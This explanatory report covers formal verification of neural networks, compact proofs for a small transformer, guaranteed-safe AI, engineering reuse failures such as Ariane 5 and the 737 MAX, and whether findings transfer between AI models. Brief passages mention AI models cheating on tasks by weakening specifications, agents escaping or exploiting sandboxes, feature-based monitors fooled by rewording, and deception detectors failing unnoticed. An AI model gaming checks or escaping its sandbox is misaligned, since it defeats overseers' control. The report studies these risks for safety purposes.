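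As of 2025, networks in the field's main competition had between a few hundred and a few million weights, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Dolcetti and colleagues also point out that most of this research uses simple architectures and tasks unlike those of real products.

By September 2026, researchers could verify some properties of single layers in small language models. Researchers read a model's features from sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for its layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how far these stand-ins can depart from the original layers when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, replacing one word with a synonym changed the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen to features for workplace culture. A monitor relying on those features would have let a dangerous request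 through.

For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff certified a limit on the gap between the stand-in and the layer. In later layers, the gap was arguably too large for the features to mean much. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify reduced the certified limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest under rewording. Part of this instability came from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

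These proofs can't be joined into one for the whole model. The tools could not track every rewording through the earlier layers, so Ladner and Althoff used examples to build a separate region at each layer. Nobody has proved that these regions contain the model's activity for every rewording.

### Why good behavior lacks a specification

Even a tool that could handle a whole language model would need a precise property to prove. Engineers have to describe the system, its surroundings and the property mathematically. They can do this for a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, because its inputs are quantities such as distances and speeds. For a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, they would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how. They can avoid part of this problem by specifying what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance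 from any object, and then working out what that requires of the camera.

Developers might want to prove that a general assistant never gives an answer that helps someone cause harm. But the same sentence about the lethal dose of a drug might help a nurse prevent a death or help someone else cause one, depending on facts that are not in the text. Developers could define harm as whatever a second network labels harmful. That definition is precise, but a proof would only show that the assistant's answers agree with the second network's labels, including the mistaken ones.

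*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from 11 countries, lists specification and validation as a research area separate from verification. Even with faster verification tools, people would still have to decide what an assistant should do.

### A full proof for a very small transformer

Researchers can completely specify correct behavior if the task is simple enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check every one. The researchers wanted to know whether understanding how the network worked would let them prove its accuracy with much less computation.

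Write *M*(*t*) for the network's answer to an input *t*, and let *f* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The average of *f* over all inputs is the network's accuracy. Each proof establishes a lower bound *b* on it:

average of *f*(correct answer, *M*(*t*)) ≥ *b*

The proof consists of a program *C* that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument *Q* that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Researchers prove *Q* once, then run *C* on a particular network to get a lower bound *b* on its accuracy. Since *Q* is short, the proof's length depends almost entirely on how much computation *C* does. A program that always returned 0 would give a very short, valid proof, but the bound would be useless. At the other extreme, *C* can run the network on every input, which takes about 2^47 operations and certifies the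 exact accuracy, on average 99.92%.

To find something in between, the researchers studied how the network works. Its single layer uses attention, which gives each of the four numbers a weight and combines information from them in those proportions. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then mostly copies the number with the greatest weight to its output. If the input is 12, 50, 7 and 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets most of the rest. Inputs such as 50, 49, 49 and 49 are harder, because 50 gets only a little more than half.

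The first shortcut uses the network's structure. Information reaches the output through two circuits, one that determines where the attention goes and one that determines what gets copied, and through a direct path from the last number in the input. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of two distracting numbers can't do more damage than the worse of the two would alone. The researchers therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the input 12, 30, 50 and 7, for instance, they check inputs made of 50, 7 and 12, and others made of 50, 7 and 30. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right.

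The number of cases now grows with 64^3 instead of 64^4, and assuming the worst order of the numbers saves more work. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and certifies 95.3%. The network's accuracy hasn't changed, but the certified figure is lower because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't rule out a mistake.

A more abstract proof uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. If the largest number is 50, much smaller numbers get so little attention that the proof can assume each does as much damage as the worst of them. The proof takes about 2^21 operations and certifies 70.2%.

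| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the network | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention works | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path, with a careful limit on the error | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a cruder limit on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The researchers had trained 151 networks on this task from different random starting points and studied one in detail. Because *Q* holds for any weights, they could run *C* on each of the others without proving anything new. If one of those networks had worked differently, *C* would still have returned a valid bound, though probably a low one. The bounds were similar across networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points for the second proof in the table and 3.3 for the third. The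 researchers also tested the method on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

### How small unexplained terms ruin the bound

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the proof bounds the error from simplifying the direct path. Although that path has almost no effect on the network's answers, the proof with the cruder bound certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

To test an explanation by experiment, researchers often remove whatever it doesn't cover and see whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues removed the part of attention that depends on the order of the input numbers, and average accuracy stayed almost the same. For a proof, they had to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would lower accuracy the most. If 10,000 small errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 100. In the worst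 case they add up to 10,000, and researchers have to use that figure unless they can prove that the errors cancel.

Some of the loss comes from treating related quantities as if they were separate. Suppose one term is *y*, which can be anything from 0 to 10, and another is −*y* plus a remainder between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1. A quick calculation that adds each term's lowest value gives −10.1, because it uses *y* = 0 in the first term and *y* = 10 in the second. The researchers knew that the second term depends mostly on *y*, so they could group the terms differently and avoid this. Without the regrouping, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

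Deeper networks make the problem worse. If each layer can at most double the error from the previous layer and add up to 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after 30 layers is more than ten million. The actual error may stay tiny, and researchers can check this on as many inputs as they like, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

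Some researchers suggest that the field might have to give up worst-case guarantees and rely on arguments about how a network typically behaves. That would make larger networks easier to handle, but it would also remove much of the reason for wanting a proof, since attackers look for atypical inputs and a hidden flaw need not behave like random noise.

### Follow-up work on compact proofs

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task, and later researchers have tried to automate them. *Interactions between crosscoder features (2026)* describes how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of a small story-writing model with 33 million weights, but for the whole model the errors are too large for the bound to be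 useful.

Much of the error comes from multiple features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. The strongest feature's share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity. This reduces one source of error, but a proof for the whole model still seems some way off.

Compact proofs may be more useful for now as a way to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two published accounts of the same small network that each looked valid but contradicted each other. They consider compact proofs a promising way to compare such accounts, because explanations that are both short and accurate give better proofs. A later, more detailed account of that task gave a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also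 found tighter bounds for those of their 151 networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Compact proofs are a stricter test than swapping states on a sample of inputs, because leaving something out of an explanation worsens the bound even if the omission never shows up in the sample.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system can affect and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then have to show that the system's actions meet the specification in that model, ideally by proof. Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a research program along these lines, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

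The strongest argument for this approach is that the guarantee need not depend on understanding the AI. If a model proposes a plan or a program together with a proof, a small checker can test whether the proof is valid, even if the model is huge, unreadable or hostile. It also doesn't matter whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is a serious problem for behavioral tests. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could use the work of a system more capable than they are.

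Critics reply that the hard part is describing the world. To prove that a laboratory robot will never release a pathogen, engineers would need a reliable model of the lab's air, building, equipment and staff. If the model leaves out a cracked seal, the pathogen can escape even though the proof is valid. Even for seL4, where the relevant world is mostly one processor, its developers warn that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". An AI that searches hard for a plan may also be especially likely to find one that meets the specification by exploiting what the model omits.

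Each argument is right about a different kind of task. Guaranteed-safe methods already work for software like cryptographic routines and file converters, which have specifications that experts can read and few effects outside the computer. A general assistant that advises people on medicine or politics has no comparable specification, and no one is close to proving that it will do no harm.

Recent work on systems of several agents has the same limits. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves a theorem about teams of AI components arranged in a hierarchy, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it. If every component keeps its own rules, and each supervisor approves a joint step only when the rules connecting its components hold, then the whole hierarchy refines its top-level specification. This extends assume-guarantee reasoning to components that act at different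 speeds. Gopinath also wants specifications to limit a system from both sides:

required behavior ⊆ possible behavior ⊆ permitted behavior

Without the first condition, an assistant could satisfy its specification by refusing every task. The theorem doesn't determine either limit. The proposed system for checking proofs while agents work doesn't exist yet, and someone would also have to prove that the real software and its effects on the outside world match the model.

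### When AI writes the proofs

AI can now write some proofs in minutes, as Claude Code did for Vin and colleagues' drone. If AI had written all of seL4's proofs without human effort, the project would have taken nearly 90% less work, based on Klein and colleagues' figures. The abstract specification took only about four person-months. AI could also help with maintenance by repairing a proof after each change to the code.

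Engineers would then spend most of their effort on the specification and the assumptions, where many known faults in verified software have been. They don't need to read a proof that a checker has accepted, but they do need to confirm what it proves, which axioms it uses, and that the checker ran. The failures that Symbolic Software reports would be easier to miss among thousands of AI-written proofs. Models that cheat on programming tasks might also cheat here, for example by weakening a specification until it is easy to meet.

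AI is less certain to reduce the work of verifying trained networks. It can find a proof faster than a person can, but it can't find a short proof if none exists. Most of the 2^47 operations in the exhaustive proof for the small transformer go into running the network, and a more skilled proof writer wouldn't reduce their number. An AI might discover why the unexplained errors cancel, which would make shorter proofs possible. If no short explanation exists, developers will have to accept a weaker guarantee or train networks that are easier to verify.

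In the meantime, developers can verify the ordinary software around a network, such as the kernel that separates an AI agent from the rest of a machine. Verifying this software would remove some of the vulnerabilities that agents now find in their sandboxes. It would not have prevented the attacks during Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026, because a proof about the sandbox would probably have assumed the machines were offline.

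## Reusing verified designs in ordinary engineering

Engineers who reuse a verified design also take over the assumptions behind its verification, usually in a new setting. They do it because verifying a new design from the beginning is slow and expensive. Their reasoning has this form:

1. System *A* has property *P*.
2. System *B* resembles *A* in certain respects, *R*.
3. *P* depends only on *R*.
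4. Therefore *B* has *P*.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Engineers can check the first by testing *A*, and the second by comparing *A* with *B*. The third, that nothing outside *R* matters, is harder to check because they have to know why *A* has the property. It is also the easiest to skip, since people can compare two designs in great detail without asking what the property depends on.

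Suppose a machine uses the four-bit adder for sums that never exceed 15, and has never made a mistake. Engineers copy the adder into a second machine where sums can reach 20. The two circuits are identical, but the second gives wrong answers for sums above 15, because correct addition depended on the inputs as well as the gates. The engineers could have avoided relying on the third premise by testing the second machine with its own inputs, though reuse would then have saved them less work.

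### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up little more than 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system's design, especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

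Part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that the developers thought it unwise to change something that worked.

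After lift-off the alignment results were meaningless, but the program kept calculating them. One of them, called horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed.

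The developers knew that conversions could fail this way. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80%, and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This belief was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the belief, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

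The rocket carried two reference systems with identical hardware and software. The backup failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Both shut down because their specification required them to stop after any such error. Stopping makes sense after a random hardware fault, which the other unit is unlikely to share, but here it turned off two healthy computers. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

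The supplier could have caught the fault with a fairly simple test, by putting the reference system on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's expected flight. Engineers could also have caught it when they simulated complete flights, but they used software models in place of the real reference systems. They had planned to include the real ones but dropped the idea in 1992, because they considered the units already fully qualified and because the test electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough to check the guidance. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the real equipment. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

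Ariane 4 did have a good record, and the two systems were nearly identical. The third premise was false, because the record also depended on how Ariane 4 flew. The board blamed "specification and design errors", and the unprotected conversion can reasonably be called a fault that had been latent for years. But the supplier had followed its specification, and the fault could not have caused a failure on any normal Ariane 4 flight, so it became fatal only because the context changed.

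### Changed aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which manufacturers can apply to amend when they change the design. Under the American rule for changed products, a significantly changed aircraft normally has to meet the latest safety requirements. The manufacturer can keep to older requirements for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or would add little to safety. Applying the rule therefore depends mostly on someone deciding how far the consequences of a change reach, which is the third premise again.

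Regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX as a further version in 2017. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. In some steep maneuvers they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers, in which it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, the company extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing also stopped requiring a second trigger, the force of the maneuver, so a single faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow could activate the system.

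Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and stop it within seconds, using a procedure 737 pilots already knew. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which also sets off other warnings that compete for the pilots' attention. The FAA had let the MAX keep parts of an older cockpit warning system because it accepted that a full upgrade was impractical. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, since Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

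In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide.

The 737 MAX is a harder case than Ariane 5, because much of the reasoning from older 737s was sound. Decades of experience with the fuselage and many other parts carried over, and a familiar cockpit can prevent mistakes. Manufacturers might also put off improvements if every change required a completely new certificate. The mistake was to carry over the claim that pilots could handle a runaway stabilizer. They had been able to on earlier 737s, but that depended partly on how the failure looked from the cockpit, which MCAS changed.

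An international team of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification in 2019 found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA. The following year, Congress told the FAA to make sure someone considers how proposed changes affect the whole aircraft.

### Components that are "proven in use"

Some safety standards let engineers rely on a component's service record instead of repeating all of its original verification. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics and software, calls such a component "proven in use". Engineers need documented experience showing that dangerous faults are rare enough. The component must have a clearly limited function, and its new conditions of use must be identical or similar to the old ones. These conditions include its inputs, configuration, physical surroundings and the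 way people operate it. Engineers must show by analysis or testing that each difference doesn't reduce safety.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, sets numerical targets. For its strictest safety level, a component must cause fewer than one observable incident in a billion hours, with 70% confidence. If there have been no incidents, the calculation is the same as for the 3/*n* bound, except that a clean record now only has to be less than 30% likely at the highest permitted rate:

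(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.3, so *n* ≈ 1.2/*p*

With *p* at one in a billion per hour, *n* is about 1.2 billion hours. Three million cars, each running 400 hours a year, would reach that total in one year. A widely sold component can therefore accumulate evidence that Butler and Finelli showed testers could not feasibly collect. At the 95% confidence used earlier, the component would need about three billion hours.

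Hours of past operation count as evidence of reliability only if people would have noticed and reported failures. The Therac-25 reused software from an earlier machine whose hardware safety devices had hidden the software's faults, so the earlier record made the software look safer than it was. The hours must also come from comparable use. Comparing the trajectories of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have shown that Ariane 4's reference system failed this condition for Ariane 5, however many flights it had completed.

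### Substantial equivalence and chains of medical devices

American regulators apply the transfer argument to medical devices on a large scale. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device then falls into the same risk class as its predicate and has to meet the same requirements, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

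The two devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ. The Digital Medicine Society's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* sets out the steps. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the devices are not equivalent. If they don't, the agency reviews the manufacturer's methods for testing the differences, and then the results. The "different questions" step comes closest to checking the third premise, since the reviewer must judge which differences could matter.

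Even if every such judgment is reasonable, a long series of them can produce a device very different from the original. Suppose each new device may differ from its predicate by 5% in some dimension. After 20 generations the total difference can reach about 165%, because 1.05^20 is about 2.65. Comparing each device with the original under the same limit would keep the difference to 5%.

Critics call this drift "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009. That ancestry spans 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including one in the category for surgical gauze and another in the category for operating tables. A device's ancestry can therefore include very different kinds of device, but a change of category is not evidence of harm, and the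 robot's maker probably supplied additional tests.

The ASR XL hip implant is a clearer failure. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg recount, it combined three features, and its manufacturer justified each by comparing it with a different predicate device. Nobody tested the combination in patients before the implant went on sale, and it was recalled because it shed metal particles. Each comparison may have been correct for its own feature, but the shedding was a property of the whole implant.

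Outsiders often can't tell what evidence supports the design at the start of a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. None had clinical data in the FDA's public database. Two had been on sale before the law took effect in 1976, six had no public summary, and the summaries of the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results. The FDA may have reviewed more evidence than it published.

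Faults may also pass down a chain of predicates. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that new devices whose predicates had been subject to a recall in the FDA's most serious category were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have such a recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some of this difference could arise because some kinds of device are riskier than others, which matching may not fully correct for. In a second analysis, reported by MedTech Dive, devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which fits the idea behind "proven in use" that a long record is some evidence of safety.

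It is also unclear how much safer patients would be if more devices went through full approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices. Although 97% of the recalled devices came through 510(k), a device with full approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of a 510(k) device. Full approval is for the riskiest devices, so the higher hazard doesn't show that clinical trials are useless, and we can't tell which process is better by counting recalls.

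### Updating medical devices that use AI

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that about 1,450 medical devices that use AI have been authorized in the United States, most of them through 510(k), and that apparently none uses generative AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that more than a third of the predicates for devices cleared in 2024 did not use AI. In such cases the two devices may share a purpose, but a record of how the old mechanism fails reveals little about how the new one might fail.

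A device's purpose can also drift from that of its predicate. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers products for intensive care, describes three whose predicates were meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices were involved in 182 recalls, and that about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorization.

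AI devices raise a further difficulty because manufacturers want to keep retraining them, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and check them, and assess their effects.

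The December 2024 version of the guidance explains these parts in detail. The changes should be few and specific, and must keep the device within its intended use. For each change, the plan has to state how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It has to set the passing score in advance. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals or clinics. The plan should also state whether updates happen automatically and whether every copy of the device gets the same one.

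Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from one brand of machine. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more X-rays and extend it to images from a second brand. The manufacturer could release a new version under the plan only if it reached a fixed sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs it finds) and a fixed specificity (the share of healthy lungs it clears). Using the program to find lung cancer would require a new submission because that would be a new purpose.

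If each update is compared only with the previous version and may be two percentage points less sensitive, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this. The law contains a similar safeguard for comparisons between products. If a new device's predicate has an authorized plan, the new device must be compared with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. But a changed version can serve as a predicate once it has been cleared in its own submission, so chains of comparisons can still grow.

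Few manufacturers use these plans so far. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), researchers found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found a higher share, 16.7%, among 168 devices authorized in 2024. Little public evidence yet shows whether devices updated this way stay as safe as those whose manufacturers submit each change to the FDA.

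The four sets of rules differ in what they let engineers carry over.

| Rules | What must be the same | What engineers must check again |
|---|---|---|
| Changed aircraft | Areas that the change doesn't affect | Changed and affected areas, normally against the latest requirements |
| Proven in use | The component's function and, closely enough, its conditions of use | Every difference in design or use |
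| Substantial equivalence | Intended use | Differences in technology that could affect safety or effectiveness |
| Change plans for AI devices | Intended use, and a list of permitted changes | Each new version, against limits set in advance |

### When reuse works

Reuse works best when engineers write down what the old verification assumed. The Ariane board recommended that every review of equipment containing software state all restrictions on its use, that engineers identify the code's assumptions about its inputs, and that specifications and test requirements include trajectory data. A single line stating the largest horizontal bias the reference system could handle, which is the assumption half of a contract, would have given Ariane 5's engineers a limit to compare with their trajectory.

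Engineers also need a complete, up-to-date list of what has changed, including changes in operating conditions. The Ariane software had hardly changed, and the important change was the rocket's new trajectory. Boeing made MCAS stronger before it went into service, so an analysis of the original design could not cover the version in service.

Engineers need to test the whole system because people leave things off such lists. The Ariane board wanted complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. It also preferred to assume that software is faulty until engineers show it is correct using the best available methods, and rejected the project's habit of treating software as correct until someone found a fault.

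The 737 MAX returned to service under conditions much like these. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never overpowers the pilots. Airline crews from several countries tried the new procedures in simulators, which tested the assumption about pilots that had proved wrong before. Boeing reused most of the aircraft's existing design.

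A retrained AI device is different because training can change every weight in the network, so the manufacturer can't rely on the record of an unchanged part. The device's purpose, tests and passing scores still carry over. They are useful because the purpose is narrow enough to test thoroughly, unlike that of a general-purpose AI model.

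## Whether findings about one AI model hold for the next

When developers replace an AI model, they know far more about the old one than the new one. Three kinds of knowledge might carry over: results, methods and theories. A result is a finding about one model, such as how often it left its sandbox in a set of tests. A method is a way of getting results, such as the tests themselves. A theory explains a result well enough to predict what a different model will do.

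Suppose the old model left its sandbox in 1% of tests. Developers who carry over the result assume that the new model's rate is also about 1%. If they carry over only the method, they run the tests again and measure a new rate. With a theory of why models leave their sandboxes, they could predict the rate in advance and judge whether the old tests still suit the new model. Gross and colleagues had a small explanatory theory for their own networks, and one program based on it could certify all 151 of them.

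If a program can't run on a new model, the failure is obvious. But a deception detector built for the old model can fail unnoticed, finding no deception because the new model represents it differently.

Whether a finding carries over also depends on how similar the two models are. A compressed copy is very similar to the original. A fine-tuned version is usually less similar, followed by a model trained the same way from another random start, a larger successor, and a model with a new architecture.

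### Compressed copies

Developers compress a network by rounding its weights (quantization) or removing weights that matter little (pruning). The compressed copy does the same job with less memory.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) sets out when a proof of robustness carries over between a pruned network and the original. The pruned network is easier to verify, so engineers start there. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose that no score differs between the two networks by more than *τ* for any input in the region. The correct score could be lower in the original by *τ* and the nearest rival's higher by *τ*, so the lead of the correct answer can shrink by at most 2*τ*. The original network is therefore also robust if, everywhere in the region,

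lead in the pruned network > 2*τ*

With a lead of 0.5 and a *τ* of 0.2, the original's lead is at least 0.1, so a safety-relevant property does transfer here. However, engineers must establish *τ* for every input in the region, not just a sample.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse only part of the work done to verify the original network. Complete verification tools divide the problem into cases by whether particular neurons are on or off. The researchers' tool, IVAN, records which divisions helped with the original network and starts from those on the compressed one. In a small worked example, verifying the changed network took nine calculations from scratch and three with IVAN. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

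IVAN still verifies the new network, so a poor starting point wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. Ugare and colleagues tested this by randomly changing every weight. With changes of 2%, which altered the networks more than ordinary compression does, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting over on all five networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five.

A related technique saves time when engineers have many questions about one input, such as whether changing a few pixels of an image could alter the network's answer. The tool stores a region of internal states from which the network is certain to answer correctly. If a later question leads only to states inside that region, the tool can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, compared networks trained in six ways and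 found that the benefit varied widely, with the stored regions sometimes slowing verification down. A region has to allow for every neuron that any later question might switch on or off, so if each question affects different neurons, the region becomes too loose for the tool to prove anything. The team's own tool predicts when reuse will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier technique.

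These proofs cover robustness in small networks. For a large language model, developers have to test the compressed copy rather than assume it behaves like the original, since one of Claude's faults in 2025 involved a mismatch in numerical precision while the weights stayed the same.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. To test whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model still works after fine-tuning, researchers replaced the activity of one layer of the fine-tuned model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.9% of that ability, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the chat version.

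These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens on which the layer's activity was extremely strong and the borrowed autoencoder performed badly. Training the borrowed autoencoder on another 5 million tokens largely fixed this, whereas training a new one had taken 800 million. The borrowed autoencoder worked poorly on an early Gemma model, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual. Developers can therefore roughly estimate whether a tool will still work by measuring how much the weights or internal activity have changed.

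Only a vocabulary for describing the model transfers in these experiments. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that many of the behaviors researchers care about first appear during fine-tuning. An autoencoder trained earlier may have no feature for them. They train one dictionary of concepts on the model before and after fine-tuning, and look for concepts that changed or appeared. The training on insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave more broadly probably left most of its vocabulary intact, so an autoencoder trained beforehand could have reconstructed the model's activity well even as its behavior got much worse.

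Developers could try to limit the fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a developer can prove cryptographically that an update stayed within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a 1.7-megabyte proof covers 73 blocks of weights and takes about a hundredth of a second to check. But such a proof constrains "how parameters change, not how the model behaves". If the weights change by at most *ε* in total, and the output changes by at most *L* times as much as the weights, then the output changes by at most *Lε*. In a deep network, *L* can be so large that this limit rules out little.

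A certificate may also fail to carry over from one way of updating a model to another. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) presents CASTER, a method for adapting a model to new data, with a certificate that indicates whether the adaptation should work. Researchers also used the certificate to decide when another method, Tent, could update the model, but the results were almost the same as with no updates. They had calculated the certificate from the model's internal representation before the update, and Tent changes that representation.

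### Another random seed

Training starts with random numbers generated from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce models with different weights. According to the universality hypothesis, these models still learn much the same features and circuits, and so do models that differ in more than their seeds. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can use what they learn about one model to understand others.

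In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activity over 100 million tokens of text in five models trained from different random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five such models, found that universal neurons appeared early in training and that more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Removing these few neurons made the models noticeably worse at predicting text.

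Models can look much more alike at a high level of abstraction than they do in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of four small language models trained from different seeds and finds that the large-scale patterns are very similar, though some details differ. The researchers had studied only the first model closely and didn't know what caused the differences. They also noted that a method that makes all models look alike could hide differences that matter.

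The blogger Strad distinguishes weak universality, in which models share only high-level processes, from strong universality, in which they also build these processes from the same low-level parts. In an experiment that Strad summarizes, networks that had learned problems from a branch of mathematics all used the same general algorithm but implemented it differently. The evidence from GPT-2 fits this pattern fairly well. A researcher who has explained one model can reasonably expect to find similar processes in a closely related model, but has to search again for the neurons that carry them out.

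Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in a model, also start from a random seed, and the seed affects which features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if both autoencoders detected and reconstructed it in nearly the same way. With Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them, and with the much smaller Pythia 160M, two smaller autoencoders shared 42%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these features were easy to interpret.

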